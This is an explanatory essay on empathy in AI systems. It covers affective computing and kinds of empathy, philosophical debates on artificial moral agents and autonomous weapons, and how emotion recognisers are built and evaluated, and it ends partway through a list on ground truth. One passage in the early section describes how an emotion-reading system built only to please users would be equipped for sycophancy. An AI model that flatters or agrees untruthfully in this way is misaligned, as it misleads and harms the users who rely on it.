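# Empathy in AI systems: reading users' emotional states to choose better actions

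## What it means for an AI system to have empathy, and why it might need it

Empathy in an AI system is the ability to work out what a person is feeling and adjust its actions accordingly. Engineers have worked on it since the 1990s, mostly under the name affective computing, and have built software that estimates emotion from faces, voices, written text and bodily signals such as skin conductance. Philosophers came to the subject by asking what a machine would need to treat people rightly, and some answered that it would need empathy.

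Suppose a hospital's software assistant is explaining a biopsy to a woman who will have one in the morning. It asks how she is, and she says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. The assistant could go on to explain the risks, which she has to hear before she can consent. It could also stop and ask what is worrying her, or call a nurse. If she is frightened, going on is probably a mistake, because she may take in very little and consent without understanding the risks. If she has a tremor or a sore throat, asking about her fears wastes her time and may annoy her.

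Her *emotional state* is what she is feeling at that moment. Her words and tone, which disagree here, are *expressions*, outward signs that may show the state. *Emotion recognition* means automatically inferring the state from such signs.

### Three kinds of empathy

A good nurse in that room would do three things at once that are all called empathy. The nurse would hear the patient's voice, think about what a biopsy might mean to her, and conclude that she is afraid. This is *cognitive empathy*, which means working out what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily feeling it. The nurse might also grow tense on hearing her. This is *affective empathy*, which means feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. And the nurse would want her to be all right, and so would sit down and take some time with her. This is *empathic concern*, which means caring about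 another person's good and acting because of that care.

In people, reading someone's feelings, sharing them, and being concerned for that person often occur together, but one can easily occur without the others. A skilled swindler reads fear very well but has no concern for the victim. A relative who panics along with a patient shares her feeling but is no help to her.

The research literature makes roughly the same distinctions. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (Zhu and Luo, 2023) describes affective empathy as automatic mimicking of another's state, which some neuroscientists trace to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond to the sight of someone else's pain much as they would to one's own. It describes cognitive empathy as the ability to understand someone's beliefs and desires by taking that person's perspective. The closest entry to empathic concern in Sentience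 Institute's *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* is compassion, an emotion felt at another's suffering together with a motivation to help. Because "empathy" can mean any of these, it is hard to assess a claim that an AI "has" or "needs" it until the speaker says which ability is meant. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), whose subtitle begins "It Depends", addresses this problem.

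For cognitive empathy, Zhu and Luo, drawing on earlier models of artificial empathy, list three things a machine needs: emotion recognition, an internal representation of the emotion, and a way of expressing emotion in return. Two kinds of higher-level reasoning build on these. Appraisal links a feeling to the event that caused it, and theory of mind attributes beliefs and intentions to the person. The hospital case shows why recognition alone is not enough. A system that detects the tremor in the patient's voice has evidence that she is upset, but without appraisal it cannot tell whether the cause is the biopsy, the bill or a phone call she took ten minutes ago, and each calls for a different response.

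Expressing emotion is the component of empathy that matters least here, though users notice it most. Zhu and Luo propose that a system for product designers should express insights about people rather than display emotion. The hospital assistant could likewise detect a patient's fear and call a nurse without saying anything warm. A program can also express sympathy without understanding anything, by printing "that must be so hard for you" in reply to any message. The patient's impression is weak evidence of what the assistant has understood. Tagesson and Stenseke observe in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that a sceptical attitude can stop someone from believing in another's empathy whether or not the other has it.

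Developers have commercial reasons to make AI systems display empathy. Aulbach (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, writes that the field took up empathy to create more trust, acceptance and attachment towards its products. That goal can conflict with treating users rightly. A system that reads emotions well and aims only to please has all it needs for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or bad for them.

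### The kind of agent in question

Some machines affect people without needing to know how they feel. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Catrin Misselhorn describes a four-level hierarchy devised by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level consists of devices that merely have good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. The second consists of devices with a value built into their design, such as the alarm that sounds when an aircraft flies too near the ground. The third consists of what Moor calls explicit ethical agents, which identify morally relevant information, process it and make a decision. The highest level consists of full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will. So far, only human beings qualify as full ethical agents.

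From here on, *artificial moral agent* means a machine that can take morally relevant features of a situation into account when it acts. This puts it on the level of Moor's explicit agents. Moor compares such an agent to a chess program, which represents the position of the pieces, works out which moves the rules allow and calculates the most promising one. The hospital assistant has a harder job because, unlike the chess program, it doesn't have all the relevant information. The patient's fear may be the most important fact in the situation, but the assistant has to infer it from a shaky voice and two words that contradict it.

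Misselhorn's account of acting for a moral reason shows why the assistant needs cognitive empathy. On the standard theory, which goes back to David Hume, a reason for action combines a belief with a *pro-attitude*, meaning a desire or some other state directed at what ought to happen. Someone goes to the library because they want to read *Anna Karenina* and believe the library has a copy. In the hospital, the pro-attitude might be a goal of not pressing on with bad news while the listener is too frightened to follow it. To act on that goal, the assistant must also believe that this listener is too frightened now. Cognitive empathy supplies that belief, while the pro-attitude can come from empathic concern or from a designed goal that stands in for it.

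Affective empathy has no obvious place in that scheme. In a person, sharing a feeling may produce the belief or give the goal its force, but a machine might get both by other means. The case for machine empathy therefore requires at least cognitive empathy and a goal that uses it. Whether a machine must also feel something is a separate and much more disputed question. It concerns *phenomenal consciousness*, which means that there is something it is like to be in a state, as there is for a person in pain. Misselhorn thinks that a machine can be a moral agent in a functional sense without it. Such a machine would have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", states that play the role of beliefs and desires without any experience, and it would bear no moral responsibility for what it does. She accepts the limitation that this approach covers emotion only so far as engineers can model what it does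 while leaving out how it feels.

The same account explains the phrase *acting for the right reasons*, which recurs in this debate. It means doing the right thing because of what makes it right, not by luck or from another motive. If the assistant falls silent after the patient says "I'm fine" because the network connection dropped, she gets the pause she needed, but nobody would credit the assistant with treating her well.

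### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument for giving AI systems empathy is short:

1. Which action is right often depends on what the people affected feel.
2. People often show what they feel without saying it.
3. An agent that cannot read the signs will therefore sometimes choose wrongly.
4. So AI systems that make such choices need to read the signs.

The claim that the right action depends on people's feelings is more plausible under some moral theories than others. It follows almost automatically for a utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. Someone who thinks in terms of duties may object that an assistant must disclose the risks of a biopsy however the patient feels about hearing them. But the assistant still has to choose when and how to tell her, and those are the choices at issue. To refute the claim, a critic would have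 to show that in the situations AI systems actually face, the best action is the same whatever people feel.

Some moral decisions that AI systems face depend on people's emotions. In one of Misselhorn's examples, a self-driving car cannot stop and must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Philosophers who elaborate such cases ask how old the pedestrians are, who crossed against the red light and whether one of them is a doctor, but not how they feel. Her eldercare examples support the argument better. A care system has to decide how often, and how obtrusively, to remind someone to eat, drink or take a medicine, and the same reminder may reassure one person and humiliate another. But the decision to alert a doctor because someone has not moved for hours seems to depend much more on the person's circumstances than on their mood. The claim that such decisions "often" depend on emotions is about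 right for care, teaching and conversation, but too strong for traffic.

The claim that people show what they do not say could be wrong in two ways. Expressions might carry little information about feelings, or they might carry some but add nothing to what the agent could learn by asking. Zhu and Luo report from design research that designers learn people's opinions by listening and their habits by watching, but reach their feelings and hopes only with difficulty, because inner states "can hardly be sensed directly". Researchers studying feelings commonly resort to questionnaires. In the hospital example, the patient gave a polite answer when asked how she was, but a better question ("what bothers you most about tomorrow?") might have revealed her feelings without any analysis of her voice.

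The interesting claim is that an agent that cannot read emotional signs does worse than the same agent would if it could. The claim that such an agent will sometimes choose wrongly is less interesting because it is true of any agent. A single policy that did just as well when applied to everyone would refute the comparison. For example, if the assistant speaks gently to all patients and always pauses before the list of risks, the calm ones lose a few seconds and the frightened ones get what they need. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much the expected result of a choice improves when one learns something before choosing. If the assistant would do the same thing whatever it learned about the patient's fear, that information has no value for the choice.

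The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. A system that misses emotional signs makes mistakes, but one that reads them may not make fewer, because it can misread them. Its *detection rate* is the share of people in a given state whom it correctly flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of people not in that state whom it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 patients say they are fine and 20 of them are frightened. A system with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% flags 16 of the frightened patients and 24 of the 80 calm ones. It finds most of the frightened patients, but 24 of its 40 flags are wrong.

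Whether such a system is worth having depends on what happens when the system flags a patient. If each flag leads to a ten-minute visit from a nurse, nurses spend 400 minutes and reach 16 of the 20 frightened patients. Visiting everyone would take 1,000 minutes and reach all 20. A ward short of nurses might reasonably prefer the system, even though it misses four frightened patients. If the assistant only asks one extra question after a flag, the hospital should have it ask everyone instead of analysing voices.

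One can also accept all three premises and still refuse to build an empathetic AI system. The conclusion covers only AI systems "that make such choices", and people decide which systems those are. Misselhorn makes this point about artificial moral agents in general. Some writers call these agents inevitable because autonomous machines will encounter moral situations that operators cannot fully control. She replies that they are inevitable only if we want to use such machines in those areas. For example, a hospital that doubts whether its software can distinguish fear from a sore throat can return the conversation to a nurse.

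### Picard and the published versions

The engineering work started with Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, which cited neurological studies as evidence that emotion has an essential role in human thinking and perception. Picard concluded that machines that recognise and express emotion should be better at assisting people, and that machines with something like emotions of their own might also make better decisions. Her 1997 book of the same title argued that too little emotion can impair a person's decisions just as too much can, and that computers will need to recognise, understand and even have emotions if they are to be genuinely intelligent and deal naturally with people.

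Only the part about recognition supports the four-step argument. The findings about impaired decisions concern the decision-maker's own emotions, while the argument is about the emotions of the people the decision affects. Also, the fact that human reasoning goes wrong without emotion is good evidence about how people reason, but much weaker evidence about a machine built differently.

Later writers have made stronger claims. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* quotes a 2019 article by Wu, who claims that a machine with general intelligence "must use empathy to make decisions". Someone could reject this claim about intelligence and still agree that the hospital assistant should notice fear. The paper also reports a more practical suggestion from Inzlicht and colleagues (2023) that empathic AI might have advantages over human empathy because it does not run out in the same way and may be less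 partial to its own group.

DeBaets (2014) comes closer to the moral argument, listing four things a machine must have to become a moral agent: a physical body, the ability to learn and adapt, "empathy in action", and an orientation towards the good. This is a stronger claim than the four-step argument, which faults a machine without empathy only for the choices it gets wrong. If DeBaets is right, such a machine is not a moral agent even when it chooses well. Two papers by philosophers can also serve as support, Peter Asaro's *What Should We Want from a Robot Ethic?* (2006) and *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, though how much support they give is open to question.

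## What Asaro and Purves and colleagues argue

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) argues that a robot ethic should mainly prevent robots from doing harm and people from using robots to escape responsibility for their own actions. He treats the moral status of robots as secondary.

He does have a view about it, though. He thinks moral agency comes in degrees, and points out that people already accept this about children, who cannot sign contracts and do not bear full responsibility for what they do. Beyond mere tools, he describes robots of four kinds:

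- Robots with *moral significance* make choices that matter morally, by whatever method. A pair of dice could do the same.
- Robots with *moral intelligence* choose by means of an ethical system that people have built in, such as values for different outcomes or principles to follow.
- Robots with *dynamic moral intelligence* also learn new ethical lessons and may develop ethical systems of their own.
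- *Fully autonomous moral agents* might need consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, or the ability to evaluate their own ethics. They would have rights and would answer for their wrongs.

None of these descriptions mentions empathy. Asaro gives the requirements for full agency only as examples, so he may not mean to exclude it.

Some of Asaro's cases come from hospitals. A robot that dispenses drugs could serve patients in the order they arrive, but if a drug runs short in an epidemic, the hospital might want the robot to compare how badly each patient needs it. A robotic triage nurse would have to decide which of many incoming patients to attend to first. Asaro treats both as problems of fair distribution, about which reasonable people disagree. A robot enforces whatever policy its makers built in, so he wants people to be able to challenge the policy and hold the hospital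 and the manufacturer accountable for it.

These robots need to assess how ill people are, and only sometimes how they feel. Pain matters in triage, and a groan may be evidence of it. But the most frightened patient is not necessarily the sickest, and a robot that ranked patients by visible distress could leave a quiet one with internal bleeding until last. The cases show that machines may have to make moral decisions in hospitals, but not that reading emotions would improve those decisions.

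The paper's best-known support for machine empathy is a single sentence, in which Asaro writes that as robots become more involved in understanding and interpreting human actions, they "will require greater social, emotional, and moral intelligence". He does not define emotional intelligence, give an example of it or return to it. He is a little more helpful in the same paragraph, where he lists harm to people's feelings among the harms that robots should not do. If hurting someone's feelings is a harm, the right action sometimes depends on what people feel, which is where the four-step argument starts. But Asaro gives no reason to think that people show feelings they do not report, or that a robot that misses the signs acts worse than one that reads them.

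Asaro's main advice would lead engineers away from empathy. He tells them to look for real moral problems in limited task domains, and criticises earlier work on artificial moral agents for trying to build a general-purpose moral reasoner. A self-driving car is technically complex, but he thinks it may need no ethical theory, because it can obey the traffic laws and, if its designers have done their job, nobody should get hurt. He also prefers to start from legal liability rather than moral theory, because philosophers have no generally accepted moral theory, while courts settle questions of responsibility fairly well, even for corporations.

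A hospital that followed this advice would write down what its biopsy assistant is for, limit it to that purpose, and settle who is liable if a panicked patient consents to something she has not understood. The assistant might well need to detect panic, but nobody would have to decide whether it has empathy. The hospital could also meet the same duty by having a nurse obtain every patient's consent.

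Asaro considers robot soldiers the most demanding case. In a crowded city, they would have to tell civilians from enemies. He thinks they would lack a developed moral sense unless engineers designed one into them, which he calls difficult and unlikely. Nine years later, Purves and two colleagues argued that engineers could not design one at all.

### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. They find many earlier objections too weak because better engineering could fix the problems those objections cite. A machine that mistakes a farmer for a fighter today may not in ten years. They look for objections that would hold however good the technology became, and that would preferably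 not condemn driverless cars as well.

One of their two objections concerns *codifiability*, the possibility of writing moral judgement out as a complete set of principles that one could apply mechanically. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

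The first premise relies on the view that computers follow explicit instructions. In support, Purves and colleagues cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who doubted that a system of formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour.

Much moral philosophy supports their second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles concede much of the point. John Stuart Mill wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and Brad Hooker, who defends a morality of rules, accepts that deciding whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation.

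The biopsy conversation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the hospital gives its assistant the rule "if the patient sounds frightened, stop listing the risks". The rule fails when a patient is frightened because nobody will give her a straight answer. If the hospital adds "unless she asks for the facts", the rule fails when a patient asks only to seem brave in front of her husband. A sensible nurse can handle both patients without a longer rule.

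Purves and colleagues leave open what a sensible nurse has instead. It might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions against each other until they fit. They believe no machine can have any of these. If they are right, they say, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

Their first premise has become hard to defend. The philosopher John Danaher objected soon after the paper appeared that programmers can write only the rules for learning and have a machine infer moral principles from large sets of sample cases. He added that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in silicon, which would also avoid the problem. Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the claim that robots can only follow pre-programmed rules part of "an outdated picture of AI research".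 His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Neural networks like AlphaGo's learn patterns from examples and store them in their internal connections, not as readable sentences. Cogley thinks that much human moral judgement works similarly, as when someone recoils without deliberation from the thought of a person hurting a puppy. He also describes Noah Goodall's proposal to train a car's software on recordings of crashes and near misses, with people scoring each possible action as more or less morally correct.

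Large language models make the difficulty plainer than AlphaGo did, because they deal with moral situations in ordinary words. A chat model can give a sensible answer about the patient who is being brave for her husband, though no programmer wrote a rule for her case. It draws on what it learned from a vast amount of human writing and from people's ratings of its answers. Developers also write principles for their models, but often in everyday language, so the model has to work out how a principle applies to a particular case, which is the task Hooker thought requires sensitivity and interpretation.

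"Codifiable" can therefore mean two things, and neither makes both premises true, as the argument requires. It can mean that somebody could state the principles of good judgement and apply them mechanically. McDowell and Dancy give strong reasons to doubt this, but a trained system does not need such principles, so on this reading the first premise is false. Or it can mean that some computation, however long and unreadable, would produce the right verdicts. On this reading the first premise is true of any computer, including one running a language model. But the second premise then needs a new defence, because although stated rules always have exceptions, a computation might be able to handle them.

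It doesn't follow that language models judge well. A model may judge a case wisely in one wording and foolishly in another, and only testing will show how often. But Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that no test result could remove. They could still reply that a model's verdicts, however good, are not real *judgements*, because the model has no consciousness. Their argument would then depend on consciousness and no longer on codifiability.

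### Empathy as a demand or as an obstacle

Anyone who thinks that moral judgement takes more than rules can argue for empathetic machines. Good judgement needs a sensitivity to other people that rules do not supply, and machines are going to make judgements, so they need that sensitivity. Purves and colleagues start from much the same premise but conclude that people have a strong reason not to let machines make life-and-death decisions, because machines cannot have what judgement requires. The shared premise doesn't favour either side, so the dispute depends on whether machines can have this sensitivity. On that question, the paper is if anything evidence against building empathetic machines, although it is now used to support doing so.

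The paper also has little to do with reading expressions. Its references range from Thomas Aquinas to news reports on Google's driverless car, but include nothing from affective computing. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake a machine could make: empirical mistakes, in which it gets the relevant facts wrong; moral mistakes, in which it judges the facts wrongly; and practical mistakes, in which it carries out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. Failing to notice that a patient is frightened would be an empirical mistake. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer empirical mistakes than people do. They object to how machines would judge the facts, so even a machine that read emotions perfectly would not meet their objection.

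### The sociopathic soldier and the racist soldier

Their other objection would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. It comes from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. According to that theory, a state needs more than a just cause for going to war. It must also go to war *because* of that cause. Purves and colleagues extend this demand from the state's decision to the acts of individual soldiers. The argument then runs as follows:

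1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to decide for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, or finding it salient when thinking about what to do.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine that decides whom to kill does not decide for the right reasons, even when it decides correctly.

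To support their opening premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see the harm an act causes as a reason against it. He joins the army while his country is defending itself against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, but never attacks a civilian or uses more force than the rules allow. Many people would still be uneasy about sending him to fight. Purves and colleagues argue that these people should be just as uneasy about sending a machine, which has the same defect.

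A second soldier fights in the same kind of war and follows the same rules, but he is a racist and kills out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group. In a variation, the state deploys such men as a matter of policy. Both soldiers act as a good soldier would, but in each case something seems wrong that a list of their actions would not reveal. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes a gentler example that the three philosophers borrow to make the same point. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

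Suppose the sociopathic soldier could read faces perfectly. He would know which of the men in front of him was terrified, but he would act as before, because he lacks empathic concern and better cognitive empathy would not supply it. Likewise, if the right-reasons argument succeeds, giving a machine emotion recognition would not overcome it. The four-step argument applies only to a machine's wrong choices, and this soldier makes none. His case may show that decent action requires concern for others, but it does not show that a machine must read feelings to choose correctly.

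Premise 3 is more disputable than it looks, because Misselhorn's "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" might count as such attitudes even though they involve no experience. A hospital assistant could then pause because it quasi-believes that the patient is frightened, and the fear really would explain the pause. Purves and colleagues reject this kind of substitute, and they expressly disagree with Robert Sparrow, another critic of autonomous weapons, for assuming that intelligent machines will have "beliefs" and "desires", at least in inverted commas. The dispute depends on whether an attitude is only a matter of what a state does or also of what it is like to be in that state, which facts about weapons cannot settle.

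### How much the objection weighs

Purves and colleagues offer a *pro tanto* reason against autonomous weapons, one that always counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh, so they do not ask for an absolute ban. They apply this to landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. An autonomous mine that could distinguish a soldier from a child would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so their objection applies only to the autonomous mine. They accept this odd result, but add that the autonomous mine would be a moral improvement in sparing civilians, and that one has to weigh this benefit against their objection.

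Danaher compares two hypothetical attackers. One is a human soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the situation, so he picks a wrong target 20% of the time. The other is a machine that has no moral reasons at all but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier picks 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The deaths of the extra 150 people are hard to justify to them on the grounds that someone acted for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues can consistently choose the machine, since they say that their objection could be outweighed if a machine were significantly better morally than human soldiers. But they give no way to tell how much better it would have to be.

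A comparison with real soldiers should also not assume that they are all decent. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that troops sometimes act from hatred, revenge or other wrong reasons, while a machine that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones. He concludes that, so far as reasons go, the machine is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably, but not certainly, act well. Only ideal troops would be better, and he thinks the human lives that machines would save could outweigh even this preference. His argument depends on the claim that acting for no reason is better than acting for a bad one. The two imaginary soldiers support that claim, because most people would rather serve with the sociopath than the racist. But it is less clear how a small risk of hatred compares with a certainty of indifference, and Young needs to answer that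 before he can extend his argument from single soldiers to whole armies.

Dombrovszki disputes the requirement itself. In traditional just war theory, right intention is required of the political and military leaders who take a country to war, and armies hold commanders responsible. It may therefore be enough for the commander to give the order for the right reason. He adds that the likeness between an autonomous weapon and the sociopath is deliberate, since armies want machines without irrelevant emotions. That explains why someone would build such a weapon, but it hardly answers people who find the sociopath troubling. The point about commanders is stronger, and it also applies to hospitals. If a hospital sets up its assistant to pause for frightened patients out of care for them, the hospital is acting for the right reason even if the software isn't.

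Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also holds that the argument is unsound. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both it and the codifiability argument, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Two of the original three have since made a different argument. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they take. They say an artificial agent cannot understand this value, so whoever sends one disrespects its targets. Emotion recognition would do even less to meet this objection, because software may detect that a man is afraid to die without understanding, in the sense they intend, why his death would matter.

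The right-reasons argument is also of limited use here because it concerns matters of life and death. Purves and colleagues try to exempt driverless cars, arguing that these cars exist for peaceful purposes and only rarely make lethal choices, though they concede that perhaps no autonomous system should make morally serious decisions. The objection would apply almost fully to Asaro's triage nurse, which would make life-and-death decisions every shift, but mostly not to the biopsy assistant, which decides when to pause and when to call someone.

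### Learning from other people's reactions

Cogley's reply to the three philosophers contains an argument that supports the case for empathy more than their paper does. He reasons that robots working among people will make mistakes, however good they are, and so will need a way to find out about them. People learn of their mistakes largely through others' criticism and blame, which makes them feel guilty and leads them to act differently next time. A robot could have a functional version of this guilt, which he calls machine guilt. It would need to represent that it had done something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and use both to change how it rated its possible actions. The robot wouldn't have to feel bad, but it would have to recognise when people were blaming it.

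People express blame through tone and facial expression as well as words, so emotion recognition can be used to detect it. The army could instead give its officers a button for reporting errors, which would avoid mistaking sarcasm for praise. Reading blame becomes worthwhile where the people affected have no button or would not press it, as with a frightened patient, who is unlikely to file a report.

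In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose a design for robots that learn right and wrong from experience, as children do, and above all from how people react. They reject rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which would require a robot to understand its situation and the consequences of its actions almost perfectly.

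In their standard example, a robot watches one person hit another, who cries out or grimaces. The robot detects the reaction and lowers the value it assigns to hitting. It could detect such reactions from non-verbal sounds, facial expressions, posture and movement, and perhaps the widening of the pupils. What it learned would then guide its own actions and its decisions about whether to step in when others fight.

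The mathematics is simple. The robot has an emotional state made of four quantities: hope, fear, relief and frustration. Hope and relief count as positive and fear and frustration as negative, so the overall value of a state, *V*, is the positive pair minus the negative pair. A state with 0.2 of hope, 0.7 of fear and nothing else has the value −0.5. After an event, the robot's new state must satisfy

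*V*(new state) = *V*(what happened) − *V*(what the robot expected).

If the robot expected thanks worth 0.6 and got a wince worth −0.3, its new state has a value of −0.9. In this scheme, pride is the expectation of praise and shame is the expectation of blame, which makes them the social versions of hope and fear. Balkenius and colleagues point out that the equation is closely related to the error signal in reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns from rewards and penalties. The robot could keep a table of the expected value of each action in each situation, lower an action's value when someone reacts badly to it, and usually choose the action with the highest value.

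A robot would learn some bad lessons from a table like that. A child cries at a vaccination, and many patients look worse after hearing the risks of a biopsy. If the robot lowered the value of everything that upset people, it would stop vaccinating and stop telling patients the truth. Balkenius and colleagues do not raise these cases, but parts of their design would help. Besides the table, they want the robot to remember what each action leads to, so that it can choose by outcomes and not only by immediate reactions. They also want it to work out who caused what and to infer people's goals, for example by testing whether someone's movements fit approaching an object or avoiding it. A robot that inferred that the parent wanted the child protected from measles could count the injection as help. Much of the moral judgment would then depend on understanding goals and consequences, with the child's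 cry as only one piece of evidence.

Within the same scheme, they define a robot as empathetic when it can predict another's reactions with its own models and then mirror them in its own emotional system, and as compassionate when it selects actions that will help. The prediction is cognitive empathy, the mirroring imitates affective empathy, and the selection does what empathic concern does in a person. The equations do not determine whether the robot would feel anything while mirroring a reaction.

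The design gives emotional signs two uses, and the four-step argument mentions only one. Reading a patient's emotions may help the assistant decide what to do for that patient now. The designers, or the system itself, may also learn from many patients' reactions which way of breaking bad news is best for everyone. This partly answers the objection that a single gentle policy for all patients might make emotion reading pointless. The hospital would still have to find out that the gentle policy was the good one, and patients' reactions could help with that, though questionnaires might also work.

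Balkenius and colleagues present a plan rather than a working robot, and they acknowledge some of its limits. Their robot has no language. It could learn that hitting hurts, but it would struggle to learn that a community regards flying its flag upside down as an outrage, because the offence lies in what the flag means. It would also absorb the morals of the people it grew up among, and they ask how good an example people would set. They cite a 1961 experiment in which Albert Bandura and colleagues found that young children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A doll doesn't cry out, so the children saw no sign of pain. A robot that learned from observation could similarly copy the cruelty of people whose victims hide what they feel.

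DeBaets, who lists "empathy in action" among four requirements for a moral agent, gives empathy two tasks in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*. First, it lets a robot recognise that something has needs of its own, so that the robot rushes to help a toddler but not a magazine rack. Second, it lets the robot work out what those needs are, using sensors that measure body language, signs of stress and tone of voice. This requires at least a rudimentary theory of mind but, in DeBaets's view, not consciousness, because what a machine decides and does matters at least as much as the processing behind it.

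Like Purves and colleagues, DeBaets thinks that an action is not moral if it merely happens to turn out well, and she wants a moral agent to be oriented towards the good "non-accidentally". She thinks designers can provide this orientation by building the pursuit of the good into the machine, which can then improve through practice. Purves and colleagues disagree, because they think no design could provide it. A hospital assistant might pause because it had detected fear and its makers had given it the goal of not continuing when people are frightened. It would meet DeBaets's condition but not that of Purves and colleagues.

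Of these works, DeBaets's comes closest to the four-step argument, but she says little where the argument most needs support. She warns that artificial agents may take situations too literally and overlook deception or body language, which is a reason to want agents that read people better. But she supports the need for empathy mainly by analogy with people, whose reasoning involves emotion, and she assumes that posture, stress and tone of voice can show a machine who needs help.

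## Reading emotion from faces, voices and bodies

DeBaets assumes that people's faces, voices and bodies show what they feel, and the four-step argument depends on the same assumption. Engineers have built many systems on it, but psychologists have argued about it for decades. Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" can mean several things, as we can see from how engineers build a recogniser.

### How to build a recogniser

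Suppose the hospital wants its assistant to detect fear in a patient's face and voice. Engineers first collect recordings, usually thousands of photographs or short clips of many people. Someone labels each one, for example as "afraid" or "very agitated". Software then turns each recording into numbers. In older systems, engineers choose which numbers to use, such as the pitch and loudness of a voice or the movements of a face. For faces they often use the Facial Action Coding System, by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, which assigns a number to each visible muscle movement. Lowering the brow is unit 4, and the textbook angry face combines it with raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. In newer systems, a neural network learns its own features from the pixels or the sound wave. In both cases, training adjusts the system to bring its outputs as close as possible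 to the labels, and engineers then run it on people who were not in the training recordings.

Even facial movements are hard to measure outside a laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), reports that software agrees with expert human coders more than 90% of the time when faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Both figures are for detecting movements, such as a moving brow, before any emotion is inferred from them.

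Body sensors take measurements without human judgement, but the results are no easier to interpret. According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily measure or combination of measures reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. The hospital could use a wristband to detect that a patient had started to sweat, but not whether she was afraid, angry or too warm.

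### Categories or scales

Most systems that read faces choose from a short list of emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, often with contempt and "neutral" added. Many systems that read voices instead rate emotion on two scales, *valence* (from negative to positive) and *arousal* (from calm to excited).

Categories are more useful than scales to someone who has to act. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so they may get nearly the same scores for valence and arousal, but a patient frightened of a needle needs a different response from one furious about a three-hour wait. The argument for scales is that placing someone on them is a weaker claim than naming an emotion. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which members of indigenous communities named the emotion in a face in their own words. Across cultures, people agreed about valence and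 arousal but not about the particular emotion.

Ratings on scales are not always more consistent across cultures than reports of specific feelings, though. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed 2,185 short videos to people who answered in English or Japanese. Across the videos, the two groups' reports of specific feelings, such as fear and sadness, correlated above 0.9. Their ratings of valence correlated at 0.74, and their ratings of arousal did not correlate. This study measured what videos make people feel, while the studies of indigenous communities measured what people see in a face, so both results can be right. Still, a designer who switches to scales to avoid some cultural differences may run into others.

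A system can also report a mixture of emotions, such as 50% fear, 30% sadness and 20% anger. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) compares such automatic labels with people's judgements. People chose "neutral" less often than the software did and tended to see several weak emotions instead, though they may have felt obliged to name something. Still, "neutral" is a risky output in a hospital, because it could describe both a calm patient and one who is struggling to keep her composure.

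### What counts as the right answer

Machine-learning researchers call the label that counts as correct the *ground truth*. It is easy to establish for a picture of a cat, but an emotion has three possible ground truths, each with a weakness.

- **What observers think.** This is the cheapest label, and most large collections use it. Several people judge each clip and the majority wins. If three of five listeners hear fear and two hear irritation, the label is "fear" and the disagreement disappears, although *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that such disagreement is information a system should use.
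- **What the person reports.** This comes closest to the feeling itself. But people sometimes fail to notice an emotion, lack the words for it (a condition called alexithymia) or, like the biopsy patient, say "I'm fine".
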